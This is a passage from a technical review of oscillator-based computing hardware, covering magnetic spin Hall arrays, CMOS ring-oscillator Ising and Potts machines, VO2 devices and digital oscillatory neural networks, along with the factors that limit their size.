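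The output power also grew in proportion to the number of oscillators, which would not have happened if large parts of the array had been out of step and cancelled one another. In the 2020 grids, though, the height of the peak grew more slowly than theory predicts beyond about 25 oscillators. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because the most distant oscillators were locked but slightly out of phase with one another.

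Behera and colleagues also mapped the amplitude of the spin waves, but not their phase, using a laser spot 300 nanometres wide that covered more than 100 oscillators at a time. The oscillation weakened towards the two short edges of the array, where spin waves escape into the plain film, and the weakening increased with the current. The oscillators therefore had a common rhythm but unequal amplitudes. Every array they tested locked, and they suggest that arrays of millions of oscillators might also lock.

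TechSpot's *Researchers synchronize 105,000 tiny magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds* reports that an array of 100 oscillators locks in 10 nanoseconds and one of 105,000 in 45. The larger array has about a thousand times as many oscillators but takes less than five times as long to lock. If it ran near 26 gigahertz, it locked in about 1,200 cycles.

Behera and colleagues ran no computing task on the array in 2025, though Shaastra's magazine feature on the work, *In sync with the future* (2026), presents it as a step towards a new class of computer. The array's necks are nominally identical, and a designer cannot set the coupling between one pair without affecting others, so it has no obvious way to store different patterns. The Gothenburg group has shown finer control on a chain of only four oscillators. They placed two *memristors*, resistors that keep the last value set, on the chain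 and used them to switch it between locked and unlocked states. Kumar and colleagues regard the connections between individual oscillators as a bottleneck for computing with large arrays.

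## Oscillator-based Ising machines and CMOS ring oscillators

To solve an optimization problem with oscillators, a designer has to set each link between them individually, because the links represent the problem. The large magnetic arrays do not allow this. Most machines that allow it are built from ordinary transistors, which chip factories already produce in a technology called CMOS. In these machines, a small adjustable circuit can join each pair of oscillators.

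### From a network to an energy

An Ising machine takes its name from Ernst Ising, who studied a simple model of magnetism in the 1920s. Each atom in the model has a *spin*, s, which is either +1 or −1. An arrangement of spins has the energy

H = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between spins i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. If +1 stands for a phase of 0 degrees and −1 for 180 degrees, as in the associative memories, this is the energy function of coupled oscillators, because the cosine of the phase difference is 1 for equal spins and −1 for opposite ones.

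The earlier task of splitting a ring of four points was a small *maximum-cut problem*, in which as many links as possible must run between two groups. To turn any such problem into an Ising problem, give every link a J of −1. A link between the groups then contributes −1 to the energy and a link inside a group contributes +1, so

H = (number of links) − 2 × (number of links cut).

The arrangement with the lowest energy is therefore the largest cut.

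In *Experiments with an oscillator based Ising machine*, Roy and Ulmann (2025) use an example with five points and six links. Five links join the points in a ring, and the sixth joins points 2 and 5. Putting points 1, 2 and 4 in one group and points 3 and 5 in the other cuts every link except the one between 1 and 2. The energy is the number of links minus twice the number cut, so it is 6 − 10 = −4. No division can cut all six links, because points 1, 2 and 5 form a triangle and at least two of them must share a group.

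There are only 16 ways to divide five points, few enough to check by hand. Each extra point doubles the number of ways, and for 560 points there are about 10¹⁶⁸. No known algorithm solves every large maximum-cut problem efficiently. Many other problems, including route planning and logic puzzles, can take the same form, though this often requires extra spins.

### Rings of inverters

An *inverter* is a logic gate whose output is low when its input is high, and high when its input is low. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters in a loop. In a ring of three, suppose the first output is high. The second must then be low and the third high, which drives the first low. The outputs can never all be consistent, so a change keeps travelling round the ring while the power is on.

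One lap reverses every output and a second lap restores it, so a full cycle takes two laps. A ring of 11 inverters that each take 35 picoseconds to respond has a period of 2 × 11 × 35 = 770 picoseconds, or a frequency of about 1.3 gigahertz. The inverters are digital gates, but no clock controls when they switch. The jump from low to high can reach a given inverter at any moment, so the ring's phase varies continuously.

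In *DROID*, Kumar, Ramprasath and colleagues (2025) explain how a resistor between the outputs of two inverters couples their rings. Suppose ring A is ahead of ring B. When A's output starts to rise, B's is still low, so the resistor draws current away from A and delays its rise. When B's output starts to rise, A's is already high, so the resistor adds current to B and speeds up its rise. The falling edges shift in the same way. If each edge shifts by 5 picoseconds, the gap between the rings shrinks by 20 picoseconds per cycle, and a gap of 200 picoseconds closes in about ten cycles.

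To make the coupling negative, the designer moves one end of the resistor to the next inverter along the ring. Neighbouring inverters have roughly opposite voltages, so when the resistor brings the two wires it connects into step, the rings are about half a cycle apart.

The push between two rings stays almost constant until their edges are close enough to overlap, then shrinks to zero, rather than following a sine. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the signal passes through a different number of inverters on its way to each link, so a ring's phase differs slightly from link to link. Their simulator therefore follows individual edges instead of solving the phase equation. It ran 125 to 7,441 times as fast as a standard circuit simulator and produced a distribution of solutions similar to that of a real chip.

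### Holding each phase to two values

Three mutually opposed oscillators, as in the earlier triangle, settle 120 degrees apart at an energy of −1.5, while the best division into two groups has an energy of −1. The double-frequency signal that designers use to prevent this changes the phase equation to

dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ) − μ sin 2φᵢ,

where μ (mu) is the strength of the forcing. With no links, an oscillator at 80 degrees would move to 0, and one at 100 degrees would move to 180. In terms of energy, the forcing adds μ sin²φᵢ for each oscillator, which is zero at 0 and 180 degrees and largest halfway between. The phase can still pass through every value on its way to one of the two.

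The forcing must be strong enough to keep the best division stable. In the triangle with every J equal to −1, the best division has oscillators 1 and 2 at 0 degrees and oscillator 3 at 180. If oscillator 1 moves forward by a small angle δ and oscillator 2 moves back by δ, the gap between them becomes 2δ, and their negative coupling pushes oscillator 1 further forward at a rate of 2δ. Oscillator 3 pushes it back at a rate of δ, so without forcing the disturbance grows at a rate of δ. The forcing pushes oscillator 1 back at a rate of 2μδ, so the best division is stable only if μ is greater than 0.5.

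The worst division has all three oscillators at 0 degrees and an energy of +3. The same small disturbance now grows at a rate of 3δ, because oscillator 3 pushes oscillator 1 forward as well. Forcing makes this state stable if μ is greater than 1.5. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the best divisions are stable and the worst are not, so a μ of 1 is a good choice. At a μ of 2, the network might stop with all three oscillators in the same group, which cuts nothing. (These values assume the sine-shaped push, so they would be different for ring oscillators.)

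Allibhoy and Pasqualetti use this triangle as an example in their survey. They report that no two-valued state is stable when μ is 0.1 and that all are stable when μ is 10, which agrees with the thresholds above. They also claim that no choice of μ leaves only the best divisions stable. But by their own stability formula, only the best divisions are stable when μ is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the claim is probably a mistake.

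The difficulty they have in mind does occur in larger networks. A division's energy depends on all its links together, but its stability depends on the disturbance that is hardest to resist, so a division with low energy can need stronger forcing than one with higher energy. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti prove that this cannot happen when some arrangement satisfies every link at once. For four oscillators in a ring, for example, their condition means that only the perfect alternation is stable when μ is between 0 and 1.

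In a sample of 10,000 random 50-oscillator networks with conflicting links, each given a random division, lower-energy divisions tended to be more stable. Giving the oscillators unequal forcing strengthened this tendency.

Very strong forcing simply rounds each starting phase to the nearer of the two values, so designers often let the couplings act before turning on the forcing.

### Chips with neighbouring links

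Ahmed, Chiu and Kim, in *A Probabilistic Self-annealing Compute Fabric based on 560 Hexagonally Coupled Ring Oscillators*, built a chip with 28 rows of 20 rings, each linked to its six nearest neighbours. The links were negative, and the operator could switch each one on or off to match a problem. The rings ran at 118 megahertz and the chip used 23 milliwatts. To help the network escape poor arrangements, the chip briefly switched off all the links three times and let the phases settle again. A run took 1 to 10 microseconds.

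Ahmed and colleagues compared their chip with LocalSolver, a commercial optimization program. They measured accuracy as the number of links the chip cut divided by the number LocalSolver cut. Accuracy was 98 to 100 percent on easy problems and 82 to 100 percent on difficult ones, with an average of 86 percent on the largest difficult problems, which had 468 points. When the chip ran one problem 100 times, it divided the points in quite different ways but cut similar numbers of links.

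These percentages are less impressive than they look, because dividing the points at random already cuts half the links on average. In a completely filled hexagonal grid, every link belongs to a triangle and each triangle has at least one uncut link, so the best cut contains about two-thirds of the links and a random division would average about 75 percent of that. Random divisions would do worse on grids with missing links, and Ahmed and colleagues did show that the chip beat the best of a million of them. They consider 86 percent satisfactory because a well-known algorithm is guaranteed to reach 88 percent of the best cut on average, but the algorithm usually does better than that.

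A 2022 chip from the same university, Minnesota, had 1,968 rings. Each ring was linked to the eight around it, a layout called a *king's graph* after the moves of a chess king, and the links had five possible strengths. The chip was up to 95 percent accurate, used 42 milliwatts and settled in fewer than 50 cycles. Bowring, Anderdson and Tiffany (2025), in *Electronic Ising Machine*, list its frequency as 1 gigahertz, at which it would have settled in less than 50 nanoseconds. The phases measured on the chip were not cleanly 0 or 180 degrees, so a short software step had to compare neighbouring phases to recover the two groups.

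The forcing signal is hard to supply in a large chip. Sica and Taskin (2026), in *ROA-Based Subharmonic Injection Locking for Oscillator-Based Ising Machines*, note that earlier chips took it from an outside generator. They simulated 324 rings in a king's graph at 1.13 gigahertz. With an ideal outside signal, the network settled in about 20 nanoseconds and cut 95.2 percent as many links as a software solver. When ring oscillators on the chip made the signal, the figure was 94.3 percent. But when the supply voltage was off by 5 percent, these oscillators no longer ran at the right frequency, and the figure dropped to 78.4 percent.

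Sica and Taskin propose making the signal with pulses that travel around metal loops, since the frequency of these pulses depends much less on the voltage. With this method, accuracy stayed between 93 and 97 percent. It was slightly higher at the wrong voltage than at the right one, which they relate to earlier findings that a fluctuating forcing signal can improve solutions.

### Chips that link every pair

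Many practical problems link points that are far apart, so they do not fit a grid in which each ring links only to its neighbours. An operator can represent one point by a chain of several rings with strong positive links between them, but this uses up rings quickly. According to Kumar and colleagues, N rings with a link between every pair can replace about N² rings with only neighbouring links. By this estimate, 48 fully connected rings are equivalent to about 2,300 in a grid.

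The Minnesota group made such a chip with 48 rings in 2023. Each ring has a horizontal part and a vertical part, joined where they cross. At every other crossing, a coupling circuit connects the rings of two different spins. Each pair of rings crosses twice, and each circuit can be set from −7 to +7, so the coupling between two rings can be any whole number from −14 to +14. Bowring and colleagues list the chip's frequency as 28.5 megahertz and its power consumption as 16 to 105 milliwatts.

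The group's next published chip, COBI, has 59 spins and therefore 1,711 links. The University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* describes a new coupling circuit that uses power only when two signals interact. The designers' slides for the chip conference ISPD show four more rings on the chip, two for the forcing signal and two for calibration. On one version of the chip, the oscillators took up less than 3 percent of the area, and memory, couplings and control circuits filled the rest.

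*An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* (2026) describes a newer chip with 45 rings, 990 links and a measured power of 24 milliwatts. It takes about 77.5 microseconds per problem, including loading the problem, solving it several times and reading the answer. That is over a thousand times the 50 nanoseconds that the 1,968-ring chip would need just to settle. The two chips are too different to compare directly, but the gap shows why settling time is a poor guide to how long a user waits. Users have to break a problem with more than 45 points into smaller pieces and solve it over several rounds.

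### Three and four phases

Some problems need more than two groups. Colouring a map with three colours, for example, requires three possible values per region. An Ising machine would use three oscillators per region, one for each colour, with links to ensure that each region has exactly one colour. A *Potts machine* instead uses units that can take more than two values. It is named after the Potts model, a generalization of the Ising model.

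Gonul and Taskin (2024), in *Multi-Phase Coupled CMOS Ring Oscillator based Potts Machine*, represent each region by one ring and force it at three times its natural frequency, so that it can settle at a phase of 0, 120 or 240 degrees. This problem requires the same three-way split that spoils a two-group answer for a triangle. A five-region map takes 5 rings instead of 15.

Whether a ring responds to a signal at twice or three times its own frequency depends on its transistors. Each inverter has one transistor that pulls its output up and another that pulls it down. If the two are matched, a push in the second half of the cycle has the opposite effect to the same push in the first half. A signal at twice the ring's frequency is identical in both halves, so its effects cancel, while a signal at three times the frequency reverses between them, so its effects add up. Gonul and Taskin therefore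 gave both kinds of transistor the same width.

In simulations with up to 2,000 points, this machine scored between 89 and 92 percent on average. If the score is the share of linked pairs of points that received different colours, random colouring would give 67 percent.

*A Multi-Stage Potts Machine based on Coupled CMOS Ring Oscillators* (Gonul and Taskin, 2025) handles four colours by dividing the points twice. The network first solves an ordinary maximum-cut problem, which leaves each oscillator at a phase of 0 or 180 degrees. The circuit then switches off the links between the two groups, releases the phases and lets each group divide again. One group gets the original forcing signal and ends at 0 or 180 degrees. The other gets a copy delayed by half of the signal's cycle, which is a quarter of the ring's cycle, so it ends at 90 or 270 degrees. Each of the four phases represents one colour.

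The simulated machine coloured a 49-point grid perfectly in 6 of 40 runs, and its worst run satisfied 92 percent of the links. With 2,116 points, the best of 40 runs satisfied 97 percent and the circuit used 283 milliwatts. Random colours would satisfy 75 percent. The problems were completely filled king's graphs, which a person can easily colour perfectly by repeating a two-by-two tile of four colours. Still, the simulation shows that phases can store the result of one stage while the network works on the next. Nobody seems to have measured either Potts design on a manufactured chip.

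### Vanadium dioxide as an Ising machine

VO2 oscillators can also act as spins. The VO2 film switches when its voltage crosses a threshold, so a ripple in the supply voltage at twice the oscillator's frequency makes it switch slightly early or late. The ripple repeats every half cycle of the oscillator, so the oscillator can lock to it in either of two phases, which represent the two spin states.

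Dutta and colleagues presented a machine with four such phase-transition oscillators in 2019 and published a paper on their VO2 solver in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues list the 2019 machine's accuracy as 97.6 percent and its solution time as 1 millisecond, at least 100 times as long as their own chip took for 560 rings. Random variation in when the films switched supplied the 2019 machine's noise, so it needed no extra step to move the network out of poor arrangements. But four points have only eight possible divisions, so a few random guesses would usually find the best one. The nine-oscillator VO2 circuit of 2024 has 256 possible divisions, few enough for a program to check one by one.

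### Comparisons with software and digital chips

The standard software method is *simulated annealing*. The program changes one spin at a time and keeps every change that lowers the energy. It also keeps some changes that raise it, though fewer as the run goes on, so the search can escape poor arrangements early and settle later. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti write that CMOS oscillator machines outperform simulated annealing, quantum machines and laser-based machines, citing a single benchmark study. They add that theoretical guarantees are still lacking.

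The chip measurements give less support for this. Ahmed and colleagues found LocalSolver to be 10,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than their chip, but LocalSolver also found larger cuts. A fair comparison would measure how long the software takes to match the chip's cut, which they do not report. LocalSolver is also not a simulated annealing program. When the 48-ring chip came out in 2023, its designers still listed comparisons with simulated annealing and similar methods as future work.

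COBI's designers report that, in a broader test, it used up to 100 times less energy than software and up to 100,000 times less than a quantum annealer, a machine that uses quantum effects to look for low-energy states. The second figure mostly reflects the energy needed to cool the annealer to very low temperatures. The comparison with software is more useful, but 100 times is the best case rather than the typical one, and it applies to problems with at most 59 spins. Bowring and colleagues cite a projection that machines like theirs would need around 200 oscillators to compete with an ordinary computer.

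Ising machines don't need oscillators. *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation* (2026) describes a chip whose currents settle continuously into an answer without oscillating. It rates the chip's solution time as short and a ring-oscillator machine's as long. However, the chip's stored link strengths leak away during operation, which makes its solutions worse.

Digital Ising machines can also have many more spins. *A 28nm 27,648-Spin Multichip Digital Ising Accelerator with Pegasus Connectivity* (2026) describes a system of four chips with 6,912 spins each, in which a fixed pattern links each spin to a limited number of others. This is 14 times as many spins as the largest ring-oscillator chip described above. The paper gives a time of 1.11 microseconds for a maximum-cut problem with about 27,000 points, which appears to be a projection from measured clock cycles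 (about 155 cycles at 140 megahertz). It compares the system with other digital machines, not with oscillators.

A digital chip can also calculate the oscillators' phases. *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a design with 400 nodes in a king's graph. Clocked circuits update every phase in 1,000 small steps, using the same kind of equation that physical coupled oscillators follow. In simulations of the finished layout, a run took 5 microseconds. Over 100 runs, the average cut was 98.43 percent of the best possible, the worst was 94.19 percent, and eight runs found the best cut.

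The table compares this design with three oscillator networks. The energy is power multiplied by time, and excludes the energy used to load the problem and read the answer.

| Network | Score | Time per run | Power | Energy per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 rings, six neighbours, measured | 82–100% of LocalSolver's cut on difficult problems | 1–10 µs | 23 mW | 23–230 nJ |
| 1,968 rings, eight neighbours, measured | up to 95% | under 50 ns at 1 GHz | 42 mW | about 2 nJ |
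| 324 rings, eight neighbours, simulated | 95.2% of a software solver's cut | 20 ns | 459 mW | about 9 nJ |
| 400 computed phases, eight neighbours, simulated | 98.4% of the best cut on average | 5 µs | 95 mW | about 475 nJ |

On these numbers, letting the rings settle physically takes less energy than computing their phases, by a factor of about 50 for the two simulated designs. The computed phases gave better cuts, though on a different problem. A user who needed only a 95 percent cut could stop the calculation before its 1,000th step, which would narrow the gap, but the published results don't show by how much.

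## What limits the size of oscillator hardware

The largest ring-oscillator chip so far has 1,968 rings, each linked only to its neighbours, and the largest that links every pair has 59. The image-cleaning network that Allibhoy and Pasqualetti simulated would need 62,500 rings. The number of links is the main obstacle, but several others would remain even if links were easy to add.

### Links multiply faster than oscillators

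A network of N oscillators has N(N − 1)/2 possible links, one for each pair. That is 1,128 links for 48 oscillators, 499,500 for 1,000, and about 500 billion for a million. Each link takes up area, wiring and power. If every pair is linked and the links fill most of the chip, a chip with four times the area holds only about twice as many oscillators.

In a king's graph, each ring links to its eight neighbours, so N rings need at most 4N links. Efe, Cılasun and colleagues (2024), in *HETRI*, compare chips made in the same 65-nanometre process. The 48-ring chip that links every pair of rings covers 1.8 square millimetres, and the 1,968-ring chip that links only neighbours covers 2.1. The comparison is rough because the chips also differ in circuit design and link precision.

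The extra rings help only if the problem also has few links, because in denser problems a chain of rings has to represent one point. Efe and colleagues give the example of a chip with about 2,000 units and six links per unit, which can hold only about 65 points if every pair is linked, or more than 30 units per point. *Linearizing Binary Optimization Problems Using Variable Posets for Ising Machines* (2023) gives similar ratios for two quantum annealers, whose units are not oscillators. A chip of 5,640 units holds 180 fully linked points, and one of 7,440 units holds 232.

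N fully linked rings can replace about N² rings with neighbouring links, so the 1,968-ring chip could hold about 44 fully linked points. The 48-ring chip, which is slightly smaller, holds 48. Sparse wiring therefore has no advantage on dense problems. It also requires strong links to keep each chain together, which slow the network down. Long chains sometimes break, and finding a good layout for the chains is itself a hard optimization problem.

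A compromise is to link every pair of oscillators within small groups and add fewer links between groups. On a 600-ring chip built this way, the rings in each group locked together quickly, and the links between groups were then too weak to shift the group's phase. The chip found a good answer quickly but needed repeated disturbances to find the best one.

When users split a large problem into pieces, the software holds the points outside the current piece at their latest values and treats their influence as a constant push on the points inside. It cycles through the pieces several times, because each answer changes the others. Efe and colleagues propose a chip with several separate networks, some sparse and some fully linked, and a scheduler that sends each piece to the network that suits it. In their digital emulation, the best mixed design ran 2.6 times as fast on average as the best uniform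 design of the same area.

The shared conductor of Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich avoids separate links at the price of very precise frequencies.

### Unequal frequencies

Two oscillators lock only if their frequencies differ by at most 2K, where K is the coupling strength. Without adjustment, two VO2 devices that differ by 10 percent, as those of Corti and colleagues did, would therefore need a K of at least 5 percent of their frequency.

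Long chains need stronger coupling than pairs do. Two oscillators, one running 1 megahertz above their average frequency and the other 1 megahertz below, lock if the coupling strength K is at least 1 megahertz. In a chain of eight, with the first four 1 megahertz above the average and the last four 1 megahertz below, the middle link is the only connection between the halves. It has to slow the first four by a total of 4 megahertz and speed up the last four by as much, so the chain locks only if K is at least 4 megahertz.

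Uneven heating is one suspected cause of the breakup of long spin Hall chains. It produces this kind of pattern because neighbouring devices have similar temperatures and so deviate in the same direction. The arrays of Behera and colleagues are two-dimensional, so no single link has to hold two halves of the array together. Their closest necks are 24 nanometres apart, compared with 100 nanometres in earlier arrays.

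Stronger coupling can make the answers worse, however. *A 50-spin surface acoustic wave Ising machine* (2023) reports 1,000 runs at each coupling strength on a machine that uses sound waves travelling along the surface of a solid. With no coupling, the answers were random. Their energy fell as the coupling increased, and at the best strength the machine found the lowest energy in every run. At 5 decibels above that strength, it repeatedly settled into a few poor arrangements.

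Designers can instead adjust each oscillator's frequency before a run. *OIM* (2019) argues that this is easier for oscillators than for other kinds of Ising machine, because almost every manufacturing difference shows up as a change in one number, the natural frequency. Small remaining differences shift the energy minima only slightly. But each oscillator needs a tuning circuit, and the adjustment has to be repeated when the temperature or supply voltage changes.

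### Phase noise

Heat also makes each oscillator's phase wander at random, which broadens the peak in its spectrum. The best chains in *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* had peaks less than 200 kilohertz wide at 10 gigahertz. If the chain's phase follows a random walk, a width of 200 kilohertz means the phase wanders by about one radian (57 degrees) in 0.8 microseconds, or 8,000 cycles.

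Synchronizing a group slows this wandering, but a group of 21 that wanders a twenty-first as fast also takes up 21 devices.

This wandering of the shared phase does not harm a computation that depends only on phase differences, since the coupling keeps correcting those. But noise limits how many phases a network can use, because phases that are closer together are easier to confuse. With 16 evenly spaced phases, neighbors are only 22.5 degrees apart, compared with 180 degrees for two.

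### Delay and electrical load

The coupling delay that Cheng and colleagues tuned can be nearly the same for every link in a small circuit, but it is harder to control on a large chip, where oscillators are farther apart. At 1 gigahertz, half a cycle lasts only 0.5 nanoseconds, so small differences in delay can matter.

One remedy is to run the oscillators more slowly, so that a given delay is a smaller part of a cycle. *Scalable 28nm IC implementation of coupled oscillator network* (Neyaz, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 49 oscillators that run at about 10 megahertz. Each is a *phase-locked loop*, a circuit that compares its phase with those of other oscillators and changes its frequency to reduce the difference. The loops form seven clusters of seven, and each cluster connects only to neighbouring clusters. Within a cluster, an operator can link every pair of oscillators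 or only some pairs. The operator can also change the coupling delay while the chip runs.

The chip needs at most 147 links inside its clusters, compared with the 1,176 needed to link every pair of 49 oscillators, but it cannot directly represent most links between distant clusters. It is also slow because the designers made the loops very stable. A single loop takes about 120 microseconds, or 1,200 cycles, to settle. The team sent the design for manufacture in July 2024 and reported no measurements of the finished chip in 2025. Its first intended use is to study the stability of power grids.

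Every link also adds capacitance, which the rings charge and discharge in each cycle. This probably helps explain why the Minnesota group's 48-ring chip runs at 28.5 megahertz and its 1,968-ring chip at 1 gigahertz. Each ring in the 48-ring chip also has to be long enough to cross all the others. The links must have closely matched layouts too, because wire resistance and capacitance affect how strongly each link shifts a ring's timing. The ring simulations of Kumar and colleagues rely on this kind of regular layout.

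The double-frequency signal that holds phases to two values also limits size. In simulations by Sica and Taskin, one ring oscillator could supply this signal to about 65 others before its waveform deteriorated, even without counting the load from the wires. At that ratio, a chip with 1,968 rings would need 31 synchronized sources.

The metal loops they propose instead form a *rotary traveling-wave oscillator array*. In each loop, a pulse travels around a closed pair of metal tracks that swap places once per lap, like the edges of a Möbius strip. Inverters along the tracks replace the energy the pulse loses. Four of these loops lock together, so the same signal is available at matching points across the chip. In the design that Sica and Taskin simulated, the pulses circulate at 20.82 gigahertz, and a circuit divides this frequency by nine to get the forcing signal.

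One array could supply about 2,792 rings. It covers 0.43 square millimetres, nearly 3,800 times the area of a single ring-oscillator source, though other circuits can use the space inside the loops. Beyond about 625 rings, the rings themselves determine the chip's size. For a network of 324 rings, the array used 33 milliwatts, while five ring-oscillator sources used 6 milliwatts.

### Storing the link strengths

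Each link needs a stored strength, and finer settings take more hardware. Under the Hebbian rule, each link in a network that stores M patterns has one of M + 1 possible strengths. The Minnesota coupling circuits have 15 settings, enough for 14 patterns, which is about the most that a Kuramoto network of 330 oscillators can store. A network of 2,000 can store 84 patterns, so each link needs 85 settings, or 7 bits.

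Other learning rules produce strengths that do not fall on evenly spaced values, so rounding can do more harm. In *ODEONN*, Haverkort and Todri-Sanial (2026) tested how well a digital network with 8-bit links recalled letters of 22 by 22 pixels. When 10 percent of the pixels were wrong, a software simulation with 32-bit numbers recovered every letter. The simulation recovered 66 percent when only its link strengths were rounded to 8 bits, and the hardware recovered 80 percent. They recommend more bits for this task. Their abstract gives a loss of less than 2 percent, which matches their optimization test with simple link values but not this recall test.

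The same pair had earlier recovered letters of the same size perfectly with only 5-bit links, using a related learning rule. The loss therefore depends on more than the number of bits, probably including the learning rule and the stored letters.

A memristor, also called *resistive memory*, can act as a link between oscillators and store the link's strength, which a voltage pulse sets. Manufacturers can place these devices above the transistors, at the crossings of a grid of wires. *Hardware Implementation of Ring Oscillator Networks Coupled by BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (Choi, van Bodegraven and colleagues, 2025) reports the first oscillatory neural network with links of this kind. It had four ring oscillators on a circuit board, joined through a grid of 25 memory devices. The network ran at 8.6 kilohertz and settled into horizontal, vertical and diagonal four-pixel patterns within one cycle.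 The programmed resistances, about 2 kilohms each, held steady for two months.

When a memory device of this kind joins two oscillators, the voltage between them can accidentally reprogram it, and its resistance varies with the voltage across it. Choi and colleagues added a 47-kilohm resistor to each oscillator's output. In a single pair of oscillators, the memory device then receives only about 2 percent of the voltage difference, which is too little to disturb it. But doubling the device's resistance would raise the total resistance of the link by only about 2 percent. A device with a resistance near 100 kilohms would control the link much better, but it would receive about half the voltage, and the risk of disturbance would return.

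Choi and colleagues set the signs of the links in this network by choosing which inverters in the rings to connect, not with the memory devices. *Self-Organized Learning in Oscillatory Neural Networks with Memristive Signed Couplings* (2026) gives each link two resistive paths, one to each input of an amplifier, so the ratio of their resistances sets both the strength and the sign of the link. This doubles the number of resistors. A circuit simulation with 64 oscillators, three possible link values and idealized amplifiers restored six handwritten digits with an average error of 2 percent.

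Rewriting also eventually wears out resistive memory. Choi and colleagues programmed their devices before the experiment and left on-chip learning for later, so they did not test how long the links would last in a network that keeps adjusting them.

### Power, loading and reading

The 1,968-ring chip uses 42 milliwatts, or about 21 microwatts per ring. At that rate, a million rings with neighbouring links would use 21 watts. The 45-ring chip that links every pair uses 24 milliwatts, or about 24 microwatts per link, even though its coupling circuits use power only when signals change, as *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* explains. If power per link stayed the same, 1,000 fully linked rings would use 12 watts and a million would use 12 megawatts.

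The difficulty of removing heat from a tiny area limits the size of magnetic arrays. Each 10-nanometre neck in Behera and colleagues' arrays has a resistance of 293 ohms. They mapped their largest array at two currents. At the higher one, 7.6 milliamperes, its necks together gave off about 80 milliwatts in a strip of 4 by 17 micrometres. The array's microwave signal was at most about 4 nanowatts, so almost all the power became heat. Behera and colleagues needed an amplifier with a gain of more than a thousand to record even this combined signal.

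Loading a problem can take far longer than solving it. A link with 15 settings needs 4 bits, so 1,000 fully linked oscillators need about 2 million bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second would deliver them in 2 milliseconds, 40,000 times the 50 nanoseconds that the 1,968-ring chip takes to settle. Designers can load many links in parallel, but that takes more wires.

The number of phases to read grows only in proportion to the number of oscillators, but each reading must be precise. To distinguish 16 phases at 1 gigahertz, a circuit has to time the signal's edges to about 60 picoseconds.

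### A digital network that adds its couplings one by one

A digital ONN can avoid most of the wiring by reusing its arithmetic circuits. *Overcoming Quadratic Hardware Scaling for a Fully Connected Digital Oscillatory Neural Network* (Haverkort and Todri-Sanial, 2025) describes one built on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose logic a user can reconfigure.

Each oscillator is a loop of 16 one-bit registers, eight holding a 1 and eight holding a 0. At every clock tick, the bits move one place round the loop, so each register produces the same square wave as the highest bit of a four-bit counter. Choosing the next register shifts the wave by one step, and the four-bit number that chooses the register represents the oscillator's phase.

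To update an oscillator, a circuit adds up the weights of that oscillator's links to the others, reversing the sign of a weight if the other oscillator's wave is low at that moment. For example, if the links to three oscillators have weights of +3, −2 and +4 and those oscillators' waves are high, high and low, the sum is 3 − 2 − 4 = −3. A reference wave is high when the sum is positive and low when it is negative. The circuit then counts how many ticks separate the oscillator's wave from the reference and shifts the oscillator's phase by that amount.

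In an earlier design, each oscillator had a separate adder for nearly every link, so that it could add all the weights at once. The number of adders grew with the square of the number of oscillators, and 48 oscillators took up 93 percent of the FPGA's general-purpose logic. In the new design, each oscillator has one adder. As a counter steps through the other oscillators, the adder adds each weight from memory to a running total. The same FPGA now holds 506 oscillators.

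The logic in the new design grows roughly as N to the power 1.2, compared with 2.1 in the old one. Memory for the weights still grows as N², because serial addition reduces the number of adders but not the number of weights stored. With 5 bits per weight, 506 oscillators need about 1.3 million bits. At that size, the design used all of the FPGA's memory blocks and dedicated multiply-and-add circuits.

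The new design is much slower than the old one, which ran at 625 kilohertz with 48 oscillators. One sum over 506 oscillators takes at least 506 ticks of the fast clock, and an oscillator needs 16 sums to complete a cycle, so a 50-megahertz clock limits the frequency to 6.2 kilohertz. The network reached 6.1 kilohertz. Haverkort and Todri-Sanial found that doubling the number of oscillators in the new design reduces the frequency to about 40 percent of its previous value.

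Both designs took about 26 cycles on average to recall a letter in their largest tests. That is about 42 microseconds for the old design, with 42 pixels, and 4.2 milliseconds for the new one, with 484 pixels. The new network recalled every letter correctly when 10 or 25 percent of the image's pixels were wrong. It recalled none when half were wrong, but an image with half its pixels reversed contains no information about which letter it came from.

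*ODEONN* describes a newer digital network, on the same type of FPGA, that stores each phase in 16 bits instead of 4, which gives steps of about 0.005 degrees. It calculates the phase equation step by step instead of shifting square waves, and it uses a simple curve in place of the exact sine. Its 128 calculating circuits each handle four oscillators in turn, for a total of 512 oscillators.

This network's calculating circuits receive the oscillators' phases one at a time over a shared connection, so each update takes longer as the network grows. With 512 oscillators, the network makes about 48,000 updates per second at an estimated 2.8 watts. A graphics processor simulating the same 512 oscillators made about 42,000 per second at 95 watts, although it could have simulated much larger networks. The recall tests ran for a fixed 5,000 updates, which takes the FPGA about 0.1 seconds.

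Custom digital chips also need extra area for calculation. In *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, each unit with an 8-bit phase takes up 5.4 times the area of a comparable ring-oscillator unit. The table omits this design because it has so far run only in simulation. The table also omits the 49-oscillator chip and the rotary arrays.

The table gives the largest network built on each platform. Where that network's frequency is not available, it gives the frequency of a smaller or related network.

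| Platform | Largest network | Frequency | Connections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin Hall nano-oscillators | 105,000 | 26 GHz, in an array of 48,750 | Neighbours, not separately adjustable | Behera and colleagues |
| CMOS rings, sparse | 1,968 | 1 GHz | Eight neighbours, adjustable | Efe and colleagues; Bowring and colleagues |
| CMOS rings, fully linked | 59 | 28.5 MHz, in a 48-ring chip | Every pair, adjustable | University of Minnesota; Bowring and colleagues |
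| VO2 oscillators | 9 | 43 kHz, in a coupled pair | Resistors, capacitors or heat | Neyaz and colleagues; Bersano and colleagues |
| Magnetic tunnel junctions | 8 | About 350 MHz, in a network of 4 | One shared current | Kumar, Litvinenko and colleagues; Romera and colleagues |
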